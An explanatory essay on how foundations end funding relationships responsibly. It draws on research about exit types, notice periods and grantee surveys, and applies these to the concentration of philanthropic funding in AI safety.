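# How funders can leave grantees responsibly, and how AI safety funders have done it

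## What a funder exit is, and who funds AI safety

A funder exit happens when a funder stops supporting an organisation, a programme, a place or a whole field. The funder is usually a foundation, which gives away a donor's fortune as grants to organisations called grantees. Exits are routine because foundations change their priorities, appoint new leaders, finish time-limited programmes or run short of money. Each time, some grantees must replace the income, shrink or close. There is little research on how to leave well. Kibbe (2017), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, called the literature "painfully thin" and drew on interviews with 19 funders, grantees, intermediaries and consultants to add to it.

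AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropy paid for much of the field's early growth. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said that safety infrastructure such as the research group Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an interest in that conclusion, but Coefficient did give Redwood a single grant of $36 million in November 2025. Organisations that grew with this kind of funding have a lot to lose when a funder leaves.

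### How a grant ends

A grant is a fixed sum for a fixed term, often one to three years. The grantee may ask for a renewal before the term ends, and the funder can refuse, cut the amount or attach new conditions. Even very large grants to nonprofit research groups have end dates. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks the progress of AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood.

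Grants also differ in how the grantee may spend them. A project grant pays for one agreed piece of work, such as a study or a training course, and the grantee cannot use it for rent or another team's salaries. A grantee can spend general operating support on anything within its mission. In 2025, Coefficient granted BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety, $25.6 million in general operating support over three years, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a platform that also makes grants in the field. An organisation with general support can prepare for the end of a grant by saving some of the money or spending it on looking for new donors. One that relies on project grants may have plenty of money in the bank but none that it can legally use to keep the office open.

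A funder also exits when it lets a grant end without renewing it, even if it never announces that it is leaving. The grantee loses the same income as it would in an announced exit. The funder may not think of itself as having left, because it paid everything it promised. But the grantee may have hired permanent staff on the assumption that good work would bring another grant.

### Embedded, organic and forced exits

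*Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy* (Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues, 2023), a study of ocean conservation funders, is the fullest attempt to classify exits. The researchers interviewed 47 people in 2019 and 2020, most of them programme officers (the foundation staff who choose and manage grants). Between them, the interviewees had experience of 36 foundations, including 10 of the 20 largest marine funders. Each interview lasted an hour or more and covered what counts as an exit, why foundations move their money, one exit the interviewee had experienced, and advice for others. In 2021 the researchers discussed their preliminary findings at an online workshop with 41 people, 32 of them interviewees, and revised the classification with them.

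The scheme has three types, and what separates them is the cause:

- **Embedded exits** have a planned ending from the start or close to it. Examples are a one-off grant with no expectation of more, an initiative with a set duration, and a foundation that intends to spend all its money by a certain date.
- **Organic exits** emerge along the way. A board changes its priorities, an evaluation disappoints, a grantee performs badly or reaches its goal early, or another funder takes over the work.
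- **Forced exits** come from events outside the foundation's control, such as a market crash, a death, a government that asks the foundation to leave, or a grantee's mismanagement of funds. One interviewee described a programme that a foundation dismantled after its trustee died: "there was just no process."

Exits of each type also differ in what ends, in scale and in degree. A funder may end its work in a country, on an issue or on a project, or its support for a single grantee. A programme officer's resignation can amount to a small exit if the successor has other interests. Scale includes time, geography and money, so ending a one-year project is a different undertaking from ending twenty years of support to many organisations. In a complete withdrawal, both the money and the working relationship stop. In a partial one, the funder may shrink its grants, leave an endowment, or stop funding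 but keep giving advice and introductions.

AI safety funding has examples of most of these. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, made an organic exit from several sub-causes while continuing to fund others. The failure of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 was a forced and complete exit. A gentler exit came in September 2026, when, according to Manifund, Coefficient handed its grants for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with money to support the programme. Coefficient no longer ran the programme but still provided part of the money, and people could still apply for grants.

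The boundaries between the types are blurry. One interviewee worked at a foundation that laid off half its staff and cut back many grantees when a financial bubble burst. The crash forced the cuts, but someone still chose which grantees to cut back. Whether an exit is embedded also depends on what the two sides expect. A two-year grant with no talk of renewal has a planned ending. After three renewals, the paperwork looks the same, but the grantee has good reason to expect a fourth, and a refusal will feel like a change of course.

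Le Cornu and colleagues found that people who had been through embedded exits often did not regard them as exits. Some opened the interview by saying that they had little experience to share, and one asked, "It wasn't really an exit per se, though is it?" They also mentioned common advice on leaving well, such as ample notice and a gradual reduction, less often than people who had been through organic or forced exits. Perhaps planned endings need less care. The researchers also suggest that nobody had yet thought about what care they need, and suspect considerable room for improvement. Kibbe's interviews give some support to both explanations, since funders and grantees found expected endings easier to handle than unexpected ones, though "far from simple".

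The study's main limitation is that it includes only funders' accounts. A programme officer can report giving clear notice without knowing whether the grantee understood it. Two of the foundations whose staff took part, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies, also paid for the research. The researchers disclose this overlap and set up an outside advisory committee because of it.

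*Responsible Exits and Social Outcomes of Conservation Philanthropy* (Le Cornu, 2025) partly fills the gap by studying the Packard Foundation's exit from Fiji and Palau after about two decades. Packard had planned the departure, reduced its grants over several years and encouraged grantees to find other funding. Le Cornu sorted 50 accounts from grantees and other conservation practitioners, which split fairly evenly between optimistic, pessimistic and ambivalent, with a very few apathetic. The optimists mostly cited how Packard had handled the exit. The pessimists worried about whether the work could last without Packard, a problem that good conduct in the final years can only partly solve. Packard helped pay for the study, so the share of unhappy accounts is probably not exaggerated.

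### What breaks when the money stops

When a funder leaves, a grantee can lose a larger share of its staff than of its income, because some of its costs are fixed. A hypothetical research group has a budget of $1.2 million a year. Its eight staff cost $125,000 each, and rent, insurance and accounting cost the other $200,000. One foundation provides $720,000, or 60 percent of the budget, and then does not renew its grant. The group has $480,000 left and still has to pay the $200,000 in fixed costs. The remaining $280,000 pays for two people, so the group loses 75 percent of its staff.

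The best researchers may also leave before the money runs out, because they can find other jobs most easily. If part of the remaining $480,000 is project grants, two people have to deliver work that the group planned for eight, and close any programme they cannot deliver. The other donors have to decide whether to renew support for an organisation that has just lost most of its team. Some may see the large funder's departure as a judgement on the group's work, even if the foundation left for unrelated reasons.

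The 60 percent in the example is the group's dependence on that funder. Organisation theorists call this resource dependence: whoever controls something an organisation needs to survive gains power over it. Le Cornu uses the idea to explain why an exit exposes the inequality between funder and grantee. A grantee with one dominant funder is in a weak position to object to that funder's exit terms.

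Kibbe found the problem was worst where foundations had built a field themselves. One funder told her that the foundation had created nearly all the grantees in its portfolio and that they were unhealthily dependent on it by the time it left. Another foundation's grantees had relied on its staff to bring them together, and had nobody of their own to organise meetings once it stepped back. A dominant funder can also deter others from replacing it. "Our central presence in the field actually made attracting other funders more difficult," one funder said, because outsiders saw the foundation as so heavily involved already.

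The damage can extend beyond the grantee. Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2025) warn in *When Shift Happens* that a badly executed exit can undo progress and leave a field worse off than the foundation found it. Funders in the ocean study worried that their departures would burden colleagues at other foundations, and that grantees would face a severe gap if several funders left at about the same time.

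### The funders of AI safety

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gives mainly through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 as it began to work with more donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. More than $200 million of this came from other donors, so roughly four-fifths came from Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected them to pass $1 billion for the year.

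Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give and also runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds in which a panel of part-time recommenders advises Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn was the only funder of the main 2025 round, which was expected to distribute $34.92 million, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that about 86 percent of the recommended money was for AI.

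The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was much smaller but reached people whom the others missed. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement to do good using evidence and reasoning, and it made many small grants to individuals and new projects. Its managers closed it in August 2026. They explained in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) that they had other work they thought more valuable, and that the unusual grants they liked best created legal trouble for their host charity. The fund's replacement typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page.

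Two other funders belong on the list, though neither is now a significant source of money for the field. The people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed with the exchange. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, dates from November 2023. According to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, it aims to give $20 million a year across several causes. Manifund reports that the fund once announced that amount for AI safety alone, but that the money does not seem to have materialised and the pledge is no longer on the fund's website.

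Manifund's figures, as of 1 November 2026, allow a rough estimate of each funder's share:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M |
| Nine other funders | $61M | $584M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |
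| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than the $351 million above because it counts a different set of grants. The totals count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants. Two of the nine smaller funders have no figure for 2025.

The fall in Coefficient's share from 72 to 54 percent is also less certain than it looks. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund puts at $250 million for 2026, although the foundation has not yet published a list of its AI grants. Without it, Coefficient's share would be 62 percent. Longview's $200 million is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of the SFF's main round in 2026, providing $29 million of the $63 million that the panel recommended, so the funding of a grantee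 that receives money from both Coefficient and the SFF may be less diverse than it appears from its accounts.

AI safety also has few people making grant decisions. The recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, from Coefficient's AI staff, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. At that rate, a single resignation could cause the kind of small exit that the ocean funders described.

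When one funder supplies more than half of a field's money, the others cannot quickly replace it if it withdraws. In 2025, Coefficient gave $409 million, while all the other funders on Manifund's list gave $157 million combined. A change in Coefficient's priorities would also affect many grantees at once, and they would all turn to the same few alternatives at the same time.

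## Planning an exit and deciding what each grantee is owed

A funder that has paid everything due under the grant agreement has met its legal obligations. Most people who write about exits think the funder still owes the grantee something, and that how much depends on the funder's role in the grantee's work.

### The case for owing more than the contract

Funders encourage grantees to hire and grow, and repeated renewals give grantees reason to expect further funding. In GrantCraft's *Foundations Moving On* (2013), a guide drawn largely from interviews with American and European funders, a programme manager whose foundation made only time-limited project grants says that "grantees have long-term expectations". Some grants also draw organisations into work they would not otherwise have chosen. One funder Kibbe interviewed worried most about these grants, because a grant that supports a grantee's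 existing mission changes the organisation less and is easier to end.

A large funder may also have kept other donors away, as some of Kibbe's interviewees believed they had. If so, the grantee's lack of alternatives is partly the funder's doing. This is hard to establish in any particular case, since there may just be few other donors who care about the problem.

A funder's departure can also hurt the grantee's reputation. Laila Bell of the Skillman Foundation, which funds work in Detroit, told Grantmakers In Health, a network of health funders, that an exit "sends a signal, whether we want it to or not". If the funder gives no reason, people make up their own, and giving one takes little effort. When the MacArthur Foundation dropped several major programmes from 2015, it told grantees that it was moving its money to a few large projects and was not judging their performance, according to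 *The Best and Worst Ways Foundations End Funding Relationships*, in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy.

A funder that leaves because a grantee's work was poor cannot honestly offer that reassurance, but it can explain what went wrong. GrantCraft describes a European foundation that gave two underperforming women's funds six months' warning and eight pages of detailed criticism. One fund's board fixed many of the problems and won a renewal. The other fund ran a successful campaign to raise money elsewhere.

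### Objections and replies

A donor who funds a grantee for two years has not thereby promised to fund a third. *The Insider's Guide to Grantmaking*, a handbook for foundation staff, describes some grants as a one-year commitment to a defined project, "and that is that". One funder in the ocean study by Le Cornu and colleagues thought that foundations had a duty to move on and help other places: "we can't just commit ourselves forever". The need to help other places is a good argument against a duty to keep funding. Some participants in the study's workshop came close to defending such a duty when they questioned whether funders needed to exit at all. But most advice on exits is only that a funder should give a grantee time and help to adjust if it led the grantee to expect more funding.

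A grantee can sometimes reasonably expect funding to continue after a grant's end date. According to the same handbook, some grants are the first in a series that may last for dozens of years. A funder can owe a grantee less by being clear at the start about the limits of its support. The Kataly Foundation, which plans to spend all its money within 10 to 15 years, tells grantees that their first grant will be their largest and may be their only one. A grantee that hires permanent staff after hearing this is responsible for the risk.

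Money spent on leaving also cannot go to work the funder now thinks is better. In nearly all of Kibbe's cases, the foundation made final grants and had to delay or give up other opportunities. One foundation cut every unit's budget by 25 percent to create a fund for these grants. But Bridgespan, a nonprofit consultancy, argues that a smooth transition protects what the earlier grants achieved, and that an abrupt one can make a donor look "whimsical and capricious" to other donors and future grantees.

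Bridgespan's reply works well when the project is worth continuing and somebody else might pay for it, but it is much weaker when the project is failing. One funder admitted to Kibbe that the foundation had "a long, poor track record of staying in there when we shouldn't have". The funder of a failing project may still owe something to the staff and the people the grantee serves, but that is a reason to pay for an orderly closure, not another year of the programme. Many AI safety funders try to rank grants by how much good each dollar does. They should include the damage from a sudden exit in that calculation, but they may reasonably decide that a small closing grant is enough.

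A right to exit support could also make funders wary of new grantees, much as generous severance pay can make employers wary of hiring. Suppose a funder makes ten trial grants of $100,000 and expects to drop six of the recipients. Owing each of the six another $50,000 would raise the trial's cost from $1 million to $1.3 million, and the funder might try fewer new groups. The problem mostly disappears if the obligation grows with the relationship. A funder making a first small grant would then owe little more than clarity about renewal, while funders that had become dominant would owe the expensive support.

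That solution has a drawback, because a new field may need a dominant funder. Kibbe accepts that building a field without an established set of grantees and donors is "inherently risky", and advises funders to acknowledge the risk at the start. Much of AI safety grew this way, so an obligation that discouraged funders from taking a central role might have prevented some of its organisations from starting.

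Grantees carry some of the responsibility too. The grantees Kibbe interviewed advised others not to depend on one funder or even a few, and to plan for losing a major grant even when that seems unlikely. Some ocean funders asked whether managing an exit should be entirely the funder's job, and complained of grantees who would not accept that their funding was ending. But a grantee cannot diversify its income if there are few other donors to ask.

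### Kibbe's scale of responsibility

Kibbe places funders on a scale by how central a role they take. The "responsive grantmaker" at the low end publishes guidelines and chooses among the proposals that arrive, and the grantee designs and runs the project. A funder further along the scale has an initiative, which is a named programme lasting several years. The funder sets its goals, budget and timetable and usually invites the applicants. The "branded builder" at the high end starts organisations, commissions research and builds the infrastructure of a field that outsiders associate with the funder's name. In more than half of Kibbe's cases, the funder had taken a central role of this kind.

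The further along the scale a funder is, the more responsibility it has for a good exit. In the original article, Kibbe writes that exits are hardest when the funder has played a central role, its support was large compared with other sources, and that support ended sooner than grantees expected. Kibbe's 2018 summary presents the scale as a diagram with three questions: how central the funder is, how large its support is, and how long the support lasts.

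The last question in the diagram differs from the article's point about expectations. A foundation that announces a twelve-year programme and ends it in year twelve has given long support without surprising anyone. At another of Kibbe's foundations, the board committed to five years but the staff believed in ten, and the foundation left earlier and did more damage. The gap in expectations therefore seems the better guide to what a grantee is owed, although a long relationship also gives a grantee more time to build itself around one funder.

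The scale is a judgement drawn from interviews. Funders can't use it to work out how many months or dollars to give, but it does help them distinguish between cases. Inside Philanthropy describes two grantees that are far apart on the scale.

*Pacific Standard* was an award-winning magazine about social and environmental issues. Sara Miller McCune founded it, and she and the company she controlled, SAGE Publishing, supplied most of its $3.5 million annual budget. In 2017 McCune's foundation also became its publisher. According to its editor, Nicholas Jackson, the staff had repeatedly heard that they were exceeding expectations and had the funder's long-term commitment. On 7 August 2019 he announced that the funder was withdrawing, and the magazine's last day was 16 August. SAGE said it needed the money for its core business.

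McCune and SAGE were near the top of Kibbe's scale on every count. They had created the organisation, paid for most of it and, on Jackson's account, led it to expect more. Even if they could not afford another year, they owed the magazine more than nine days. A few months might have been enough to look for a buyer or another publisher. Jackson did find a home for the archive at the environmental publication *Grist*.

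The Legal Action Center, which works on criminal justice and drug policy, was in a much stronger position. The Open Society Foundations, which restructured their grantmaking in 2021, were one of the center's several donors and gave it about $350,000 a year, roughly 5 percent of its budget. On Kibbe's scale, they owed the center a clear explanation and enough warning to adjust its budget, but not years of further support.

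Even so, the center's head, Paul Samuels, expected the money to be hard to replace because few donors cared about its issues. Kibbe advises funders to take this into account by considering whether a field is mature or depends on only a few of them. The following year, the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott gave the center $8 million, more than twenty years' worth of the lost grant. Inside Philanthropy suspects that the center caught Scott's attention because Samuels was the only nonprofit leader named in the *New York Times* story on the restructuring. Other grantees that lost a similar share of their income may not have been as lucky.

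### From the first guides to seven principles

Ten years before Kibbe's article, GrantCraft's *The Effective Exit* (2007) told funders that exits were normal and advised them to communicate clearly, strengthen grantees and help them find new money. The guide includes a checklist that the New York Foundation used with its grantees as an exit approached. One item is whether the foundation's grant is a shrinking share of the grantee's budget. The guide dealt mainly with one funder leaving one grantee, while Petrovich's *Exiting Responsibly* (2011), a study funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, examined funders leaving whole fields. In a passage that Kibbe quotes, Petrovich calls it "disconcertingly common" for foundations to leave fields with little notice and unclear reasons.

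GrantCraft's 2013 guide paid more attention to how foundations decide to exit. Its webinar the year before suggested a need for this. According to Candid, which now hosts the GrantCraft material, none of the participants thought the exit they had been involved in was well planned or well executed. Le Cornu and colleagues later collected 52 recommended practices from ocean funders and found that most belonged at the start of a grant.

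Nearly all this advice comes from experience and interviews. Only one of the foundations in Kibbe's study evaluated its exit afterwards, and it did not share the report outside the foundation. Grantees plausibly do better with more time, more money and a clearer explanation, but there is little evidence of how much each helps.

Bell, Stephanie Teleki and Jaime Vazquez, who work on learning and evaluation at three foundations, thought that earlier frameworks looked at exits mainly from the funder's side. For their 2025 article they held focus groups and interviewed foundation staff and nonprofit leaders. Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2026), in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?*, summarise the resulting seven principles:

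1. Enter responsibly. Tell grantees at the outset why the foundation is coming and under what circumstances it would leave.
2. Make a flexible exit plan with a timeline, and work out in advance which grantees the exit will hurt most.
3. Communicate clearly and often, and give grantees a chance to respond.
4. Build fair relationships early, because they affect how hard the exit will be.
5. Plan for grantees to survive without the funder. Help to strengthen them throughout the relationship, and wherever possible use step-downs of at least one year.
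6. Prepare the foundation itself by involving programme, communications, evaluation and finance staff.
7. Record what happened and share the lessons.

One of their interviewees advised making the off-ramps (the terms on which each grantee loses its funding) "equitable, not equal". For example, a foundation might give $400,000 a year to each of two grantees, a small one with an annual budget of $500,000 and a large one with a budget of $8 million, and have $1.2 million for both exits. An equal exit would give each grantee $400,000 in the first year and $200,000 in the second. An equitable exit might give the large grantee $200,000 for one final year, and the small one $400,000, $350,000 and $250,000 over three years. The table shows how much of its budget each grantee would have to replace.

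| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grantee, equal exit | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Small grantee, equitable exit | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Large grantee, equal exit | 0% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Large grantee, equitable exit | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |

For the same total cost, the small grantee gets one more year before it faces the full loss, and the large one never has to replace more than 5 percent. When the Skillman Foundation left one of its funding areas, it similarly analysed the financial effects by budget size and other characteristics. It then designed a three-year step-down that gave more to the organisations it expected to suffer most, including small grassroots groups and those led by people of colour. It also gave grantees separate money for planning, fundraising or whatever else they needed to prepare.

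This approach can penalise a grantee that worked hard to find other donors, because it will get less than one that did not. A funder could reduce this problem by considering how much of the dependence it created, as Kibbe's scale suggests, as well as the percentage.

Bell and colleagues admit that the framework also leaves several problems open. Telling grantees about an exit early can worry them needlessly, but waiting leaves them too little time to plan. Staff often have to announce decisions that they did not make and may not understand. However much a foundation consults, it still decides when and how to leave, and it cannot guarantee that its grantees will survive. Bell advises foundations to tell grantees which parts of the plan they can influence.

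### What a written exit plan contains

Nearly everyone Kibbe interviewed recommended planning for the exit at the start, but almost none of the funders had done so. Planning later can still force a foundation to find out who its exit will hurt. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ending*, an internal list of guiding questions, shows what such a plan might cover.

MacArthur's staff first choose between three ways of finishing a programme. An "end" suits work that would not suffer "catastrophic disruption" without the money, and MacArthur typically announces it about a year ahead. An "exit" takes two to three years and includes a plan to limit harm to grantees. A "legacy" phase lasts two to five years and is meant to secure what the programme achieved, for instance by investing in infrastructure that others can use. Julia Stasch, MacArthur's president during its restructuring, told Inside Philanthropy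 that the foundation could spend more in a legacy phase than it had before.

The staff then write an exit paper explaining why the work is ending, what the strategy was and what evidence there is of results. An appendix lists every current grant by category and end date. Staff mark grants that pay for general operations, go to the field's anchor institutions or have lasted ten years or more. Readers can then see which organisations have the most to lose and whose money runs out first.

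The rest of the paper covers the departure. Staff propose goals for the exit or legacy phase, a budget for each year, the date of the last new grant and the date when all legal commitments expire. They assess the risks to partners, grantees, the area of work and the foundation's reputation, and draft separate messages for grantees, partners and the public. They also write down what they learned.

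The questions do not specifically cover what share of each grantee's budget comes from MacArthur or what the grantees want, both of which matter a great deal for deciding what each grantee is owed. MacArthur may have dealt with both in practice, since Stasch said that it would set the size and length of some final grants in close consultation with grantees.

### Why plans fail inside foundations

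The people who decide to end funding often don't know the grantees. In one of Kibbe's cases, programme staff learned of an exit about three weeks before they were to see all the grantees at a conference. They had to announce that no more money was coming and had no plan to offer. At the foundation whose board and staff disagreed about whether they had committed to five years or ten, only two of the ten grantees continued the work as intended.

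Some foundations also do not know what they want from the exit. One funder told Kibbe that planning was hard until the foundation had decided whether it hoped to attract replacement donors or only to finish its own work. Staff who do not know what the foundation wants will give grantees different accounts. Grantees then look for a more encouraging account elsewhere in the foundation, which a funder quoted in Candid's *Communicating Clearly With Grantees* considered a natural response.

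Staff changes make exits harder. At one foundation in GrantCraft's 2013 guide, programme officers routinely left after six years, which prompted the foundation to review their grants and drop some recipients. Programme officers can also lose their jobs because of an exit, as Teleki told Grantmakers In Health, so the person who knows which grantees are fragile may have gone before the last payments go out. Yet several of GrantCraft's interviewees thought that whoever started a relationship was too emotionally involved to end it well. A foundation may need someone else to deliver the decision, while the first person stays on to advise.

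Skillman formed a team from several departments, which agreed on the facts and the message before speaking to grantees. MacArthur had its programme officers help design the rules for leaving. These steps mean that somebody has thought about the consequences before grantees hear of a decision, even if the board makes it suddenly.

### Six practices that outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot see most of this internal work, and funders may describe their own exits too favorably. Nearly half of the funders surveyed by the Johnson Center for Philanthropy (2019) said they had used grantees' feedback during an exit, but only 20 percent of grantees agreed. The following practices are more likely to leave evidence in public statements, grant records and grantees' accounts. A funder in a forced exit may be unable to follow some of them, and a funder that made one small grant need not follow them all.

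1. **Reason:** The funder explains why it is leaving and whether the decision reflects on the grantees' work.
2. **Notice:** Long-standing grantees learn a definite end date at least a year before the last money runs out.
3. **Final money:** The funder provides a tie-off grant or a step-down, on terms that let the grantee use the money to adjust.
4. **Proportion:** Grantees that depend heavily on the funder, or that it helped to create, get more time or money than the others.
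5. **Transition support:** The funder introduces grantees to possible successor funders, or gives other practical help, while there is still time to use it.
6. **Follow-up:** The funder finds out what happened to its former grantees and publishes the results.

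## Notice periods: what funders say they give and what grantees say they get

A notice period starts when a funder clearly tells a grantee that its grant will not be renewed, and it ends when the funder's last money runs out. Norris's essay *210 Goodbyes* (2018), which draws on experience with about 210 final grants, opens with a clear example: "This will be your final grant." A remark that priorities are shifting does not start the notice period, because the grantee cannot tell from it whether to look for other money.

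Funders and grantees can count notice of the same exit from different dates. Suppose a board votes on 1 January to leave a field. On 1 June, the programme officer tells a grantee that the foundation's priorities are changing. On 1 March of the following year, the officer writes that the current grant is the last one, and the money runs out on 31 December. The foundation's staff may remember giving two years' notice, if they count from the vote, or 19 months, if they count from the first conversation, but the grantee had only ten months after being told that the funding would end.

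Norris advises funders to put the statement in the grant agreement and keep a record that the grantee has acknowledged it. Nonprofits often lose their fundraising staff, so the person who heard the news may be gone a year later. Many grantees keep asking for money after a clear refusal, some because they think persistence is good fundraising. A written refusal can help a fundraiser whose colleagues want to try again.

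### What a grantee does with the time

The grantee's first steps, applying to other funders and leaving vacant posts unfilled, are usually cheap and easy to reverse. If they aren't enough, it has to restructure. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the consultant David La Piana lists the main options as cutting programmes or administration, merging with another organisation, and rebuilding the board or the business plan to attract new donors. An organisation that has to close also needs time to finish the work it has promised and give its staff fair warning.

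Most of these steps depend on other people's timetables. Foundations can take months to decide on an application, and some accept applications only once a year. A merger needs a willing partner and the agreement of two boards. A grantee that learns its funding will end in three months can do little except lay people off.

Longer notice also lets a grantee save money. Suppose the hypothetical research group that gets $720,000 of its $1.2 million budget from one funder has two years' notice. The director stops hiring, and one researcher leaves after six months and another after a year. By leaving both posts empty, the group saves $312,500 before the grant ends. It then needs $950,000 a year for its six remaining staff and fixed costs but has only $480,000 in income, so the savings cover the shortfall for eight months. With three months' notice, the group would probably still have eight staff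 when the grant ended, and enough money to pay only two of them. The savings help only if the grant terms let the group keep what it does not spend.

### How much notice is enough

Norris recommends starting the conversation at least one year before the exit, and preferably two. A funder whom Kibbe interviewed thought the right length of notice depended on the relationship. For a two-year project, eight months can be enough, which means telling the grantee four months into the second year. A grantee that has received large sums for many years needs longer. MacArthur's guidance similarly distinguishes a one-year "end" from a two- to three-year "exit".

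Even the longer of these periods may be too short. La Piana estimates that an organisation often needs two years or more to replace lost funds, or to plan and carry out a restructuring. A grantee with one year's notice could therefore spend another year without the money, unless a final grant covers the gap. Norris says a new fundraising post can take three to five years to bring in more than it costs, so a grantee that creates one after getting notice may run out of money first.

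Norris and La Piana both draw on experience, and neither gives data on how long individual grantees took to replace a grant. That time must vary a great deal. Funding for AI safety is growing quickly, so a research group that several funders admire might replace a grant within months, but a group whose work the few large funders dislike might never do so.

A grantee that loses a foundation's support now has more trouble replacing the money, because it is competing with organisations that have just lost government funding. According to Candid's *Do foundation leaders know what nonprofits need now*, a third of American nonprofits have had cuts to their federal funding, and nearly 90 percent of foundation leaders have seen more demand for grants. Only 30 percent of them responded by paying out a larger share of their assets in 2025.

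Some foundations have given much more notice than the advice calls for. One of Kibbe's funders began planning its exit in 2012, called its grantees together and committed to four more years of funding. Staff took questions from the grantees and asked them which work to continue or drop, and the final grants largely followed the grantees' recommendations. Another foundation chose to reduce its funding over five years after hearing from its grantees.

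### The Johnson Center survey

The best-known evidence on whether grantees get the notice that funders believe they give is *Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019), from the Johnson Center for Philanthropy. Behrens and Gordillo surveyed members of Independent Sector, an American membership organisation for foundations and nonprofits. In May and June 2018 they invited 134 foundations and 273 nonprofits, but only 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits completed the survey. Fifteen of the 17 foundations had ended a funding relationship, and 18 of the 26 nonprofits had lost funding because a foundation left or changed its strategy. Behrens and Gordillo also interviewed four respondents from foundations and two from nonprofits.

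Foundations most often said they had given two to three years' notice, while nonprofits tended to report one year or less. In the interviews, three of the four foundations said they had told grantees at least a year ahead, but both nonprofits said they had received less than three months' notice.

The two groups disagreed on much else:

| | Foundations | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| The grant agreement mentioned the exit | 53% | 6% |
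| The foundation helped to build nonprofits' capacity | 64% | 6% |
| The foundation had a well-developed plan | 100% | 39% |
| Nonprofits contributed to the exit plan | 88% of those with a formal plan | 0% |
| The foundation was transparent about the process | 47% | 72% |
| Nonprofits depended on the foundation | 71% | 33% |
| Nonprofits got other money from the same foundation | About 65% | Under 25% |

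These percentages come from very few organisations. Most questions about exits had answers from 14 or 15 foundations and 18 nonprofits, so 64 percent is nine foundations and 6 percent is one nonprofit.

Capacity building means training, advice or money that makes an organisation stronger. The foundations mostly said they had helped with fundraising, while the one nonprofit that reported any capacity building had received advice on evaluation. Five foundations said they had helped grantees look for new funders, four of them through personal introductions, but neither of the nonprofits interviewed had received such help.

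The disagreement over planning may come partly from what each side counts as a contribution. Sixty-four percent of the foundations had a formal exit plan, and nearly all of those said nonprofits had helped shape it, but no nonprofit reported taking part in one. In the interviews, all four foundations said grantees had influenced the exit, but none had changed the process because of what grantees told them. The only conversations about the process they described were those in which they told grantees they were leaving.

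The nonprofits judged the foundations to be more transparent than the foundations judged themselves, so the nonprofits' other answers are harder to dismiss as general resentment. Both nonprofits interviewed also said the foundation had been open about why it was leaving, but a grantee can fully understand a funder's reasons and still learn of the exit too late to prepare.

The foundations apparently had time to give more warning. On average, four years passed between the decision to leave and the last grant for the work, ranging from nine months to ten years. If the nonprofits' funders were similar, some gave short notice because they waited to tell grantees what they had already decided.

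Many nonprofits also seem to have underestimated what they stood to lose. Nearly 70 percent said they had not depended on the foundation, yet nearly 80 percent said its exit had harmed their organisation or its work. More than 60 percent cut or ended programmes, and another 20 percent made other changes, such as reducing staff. Both answers can be true if respondents took "dependent" to mean that they could not survive without the foundation, since an organisation may survive comfortably after closing the programme a grant paid for. A funder deciding how much notice to give would therefore learn more by asking grantees what they would cut than whether they are dependent.

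One of the two nonprofits interviewed reported no harm. The other had received a large part of its budget from the same foundation for eight or nine years and expected the support to continue for several more. The foundation then gave it less than three months' notice that future grant rounds would include no money for it. The nonprofit changed its staffing, programmes and goals and began emergency fundraising. Its representative said that the fallout "probably actually cost us more than we actually received".

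That claim is hard to check, but suddenly losing a grant can plausibly do an organisation more harm than the missing money alone. The organisation may have to pay severance, abandon half-finished work and have its director drop everything else to raise money. A year's notice would have prevented some of that harm without the foundation giving any more money.

The survey's most serious weakness is that Behrens and Gordillo could not match the nonprofits to the foundations that had left them. The foundations in the sample may have given two to three years' notice, while the nonprofits were describing other, less careful funders. The researchers also point out that foundations that had thought about exits and nonprofits that had bad experiences may have been more willing to take part, which would widen the gap. Chance is a less likely explanation for the largest differences. The researchers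 did no statistical tests because their samples were not random, but with random samples, a gap as wide as the one on capacity building would appear by chance less than once in a thousand surveys.

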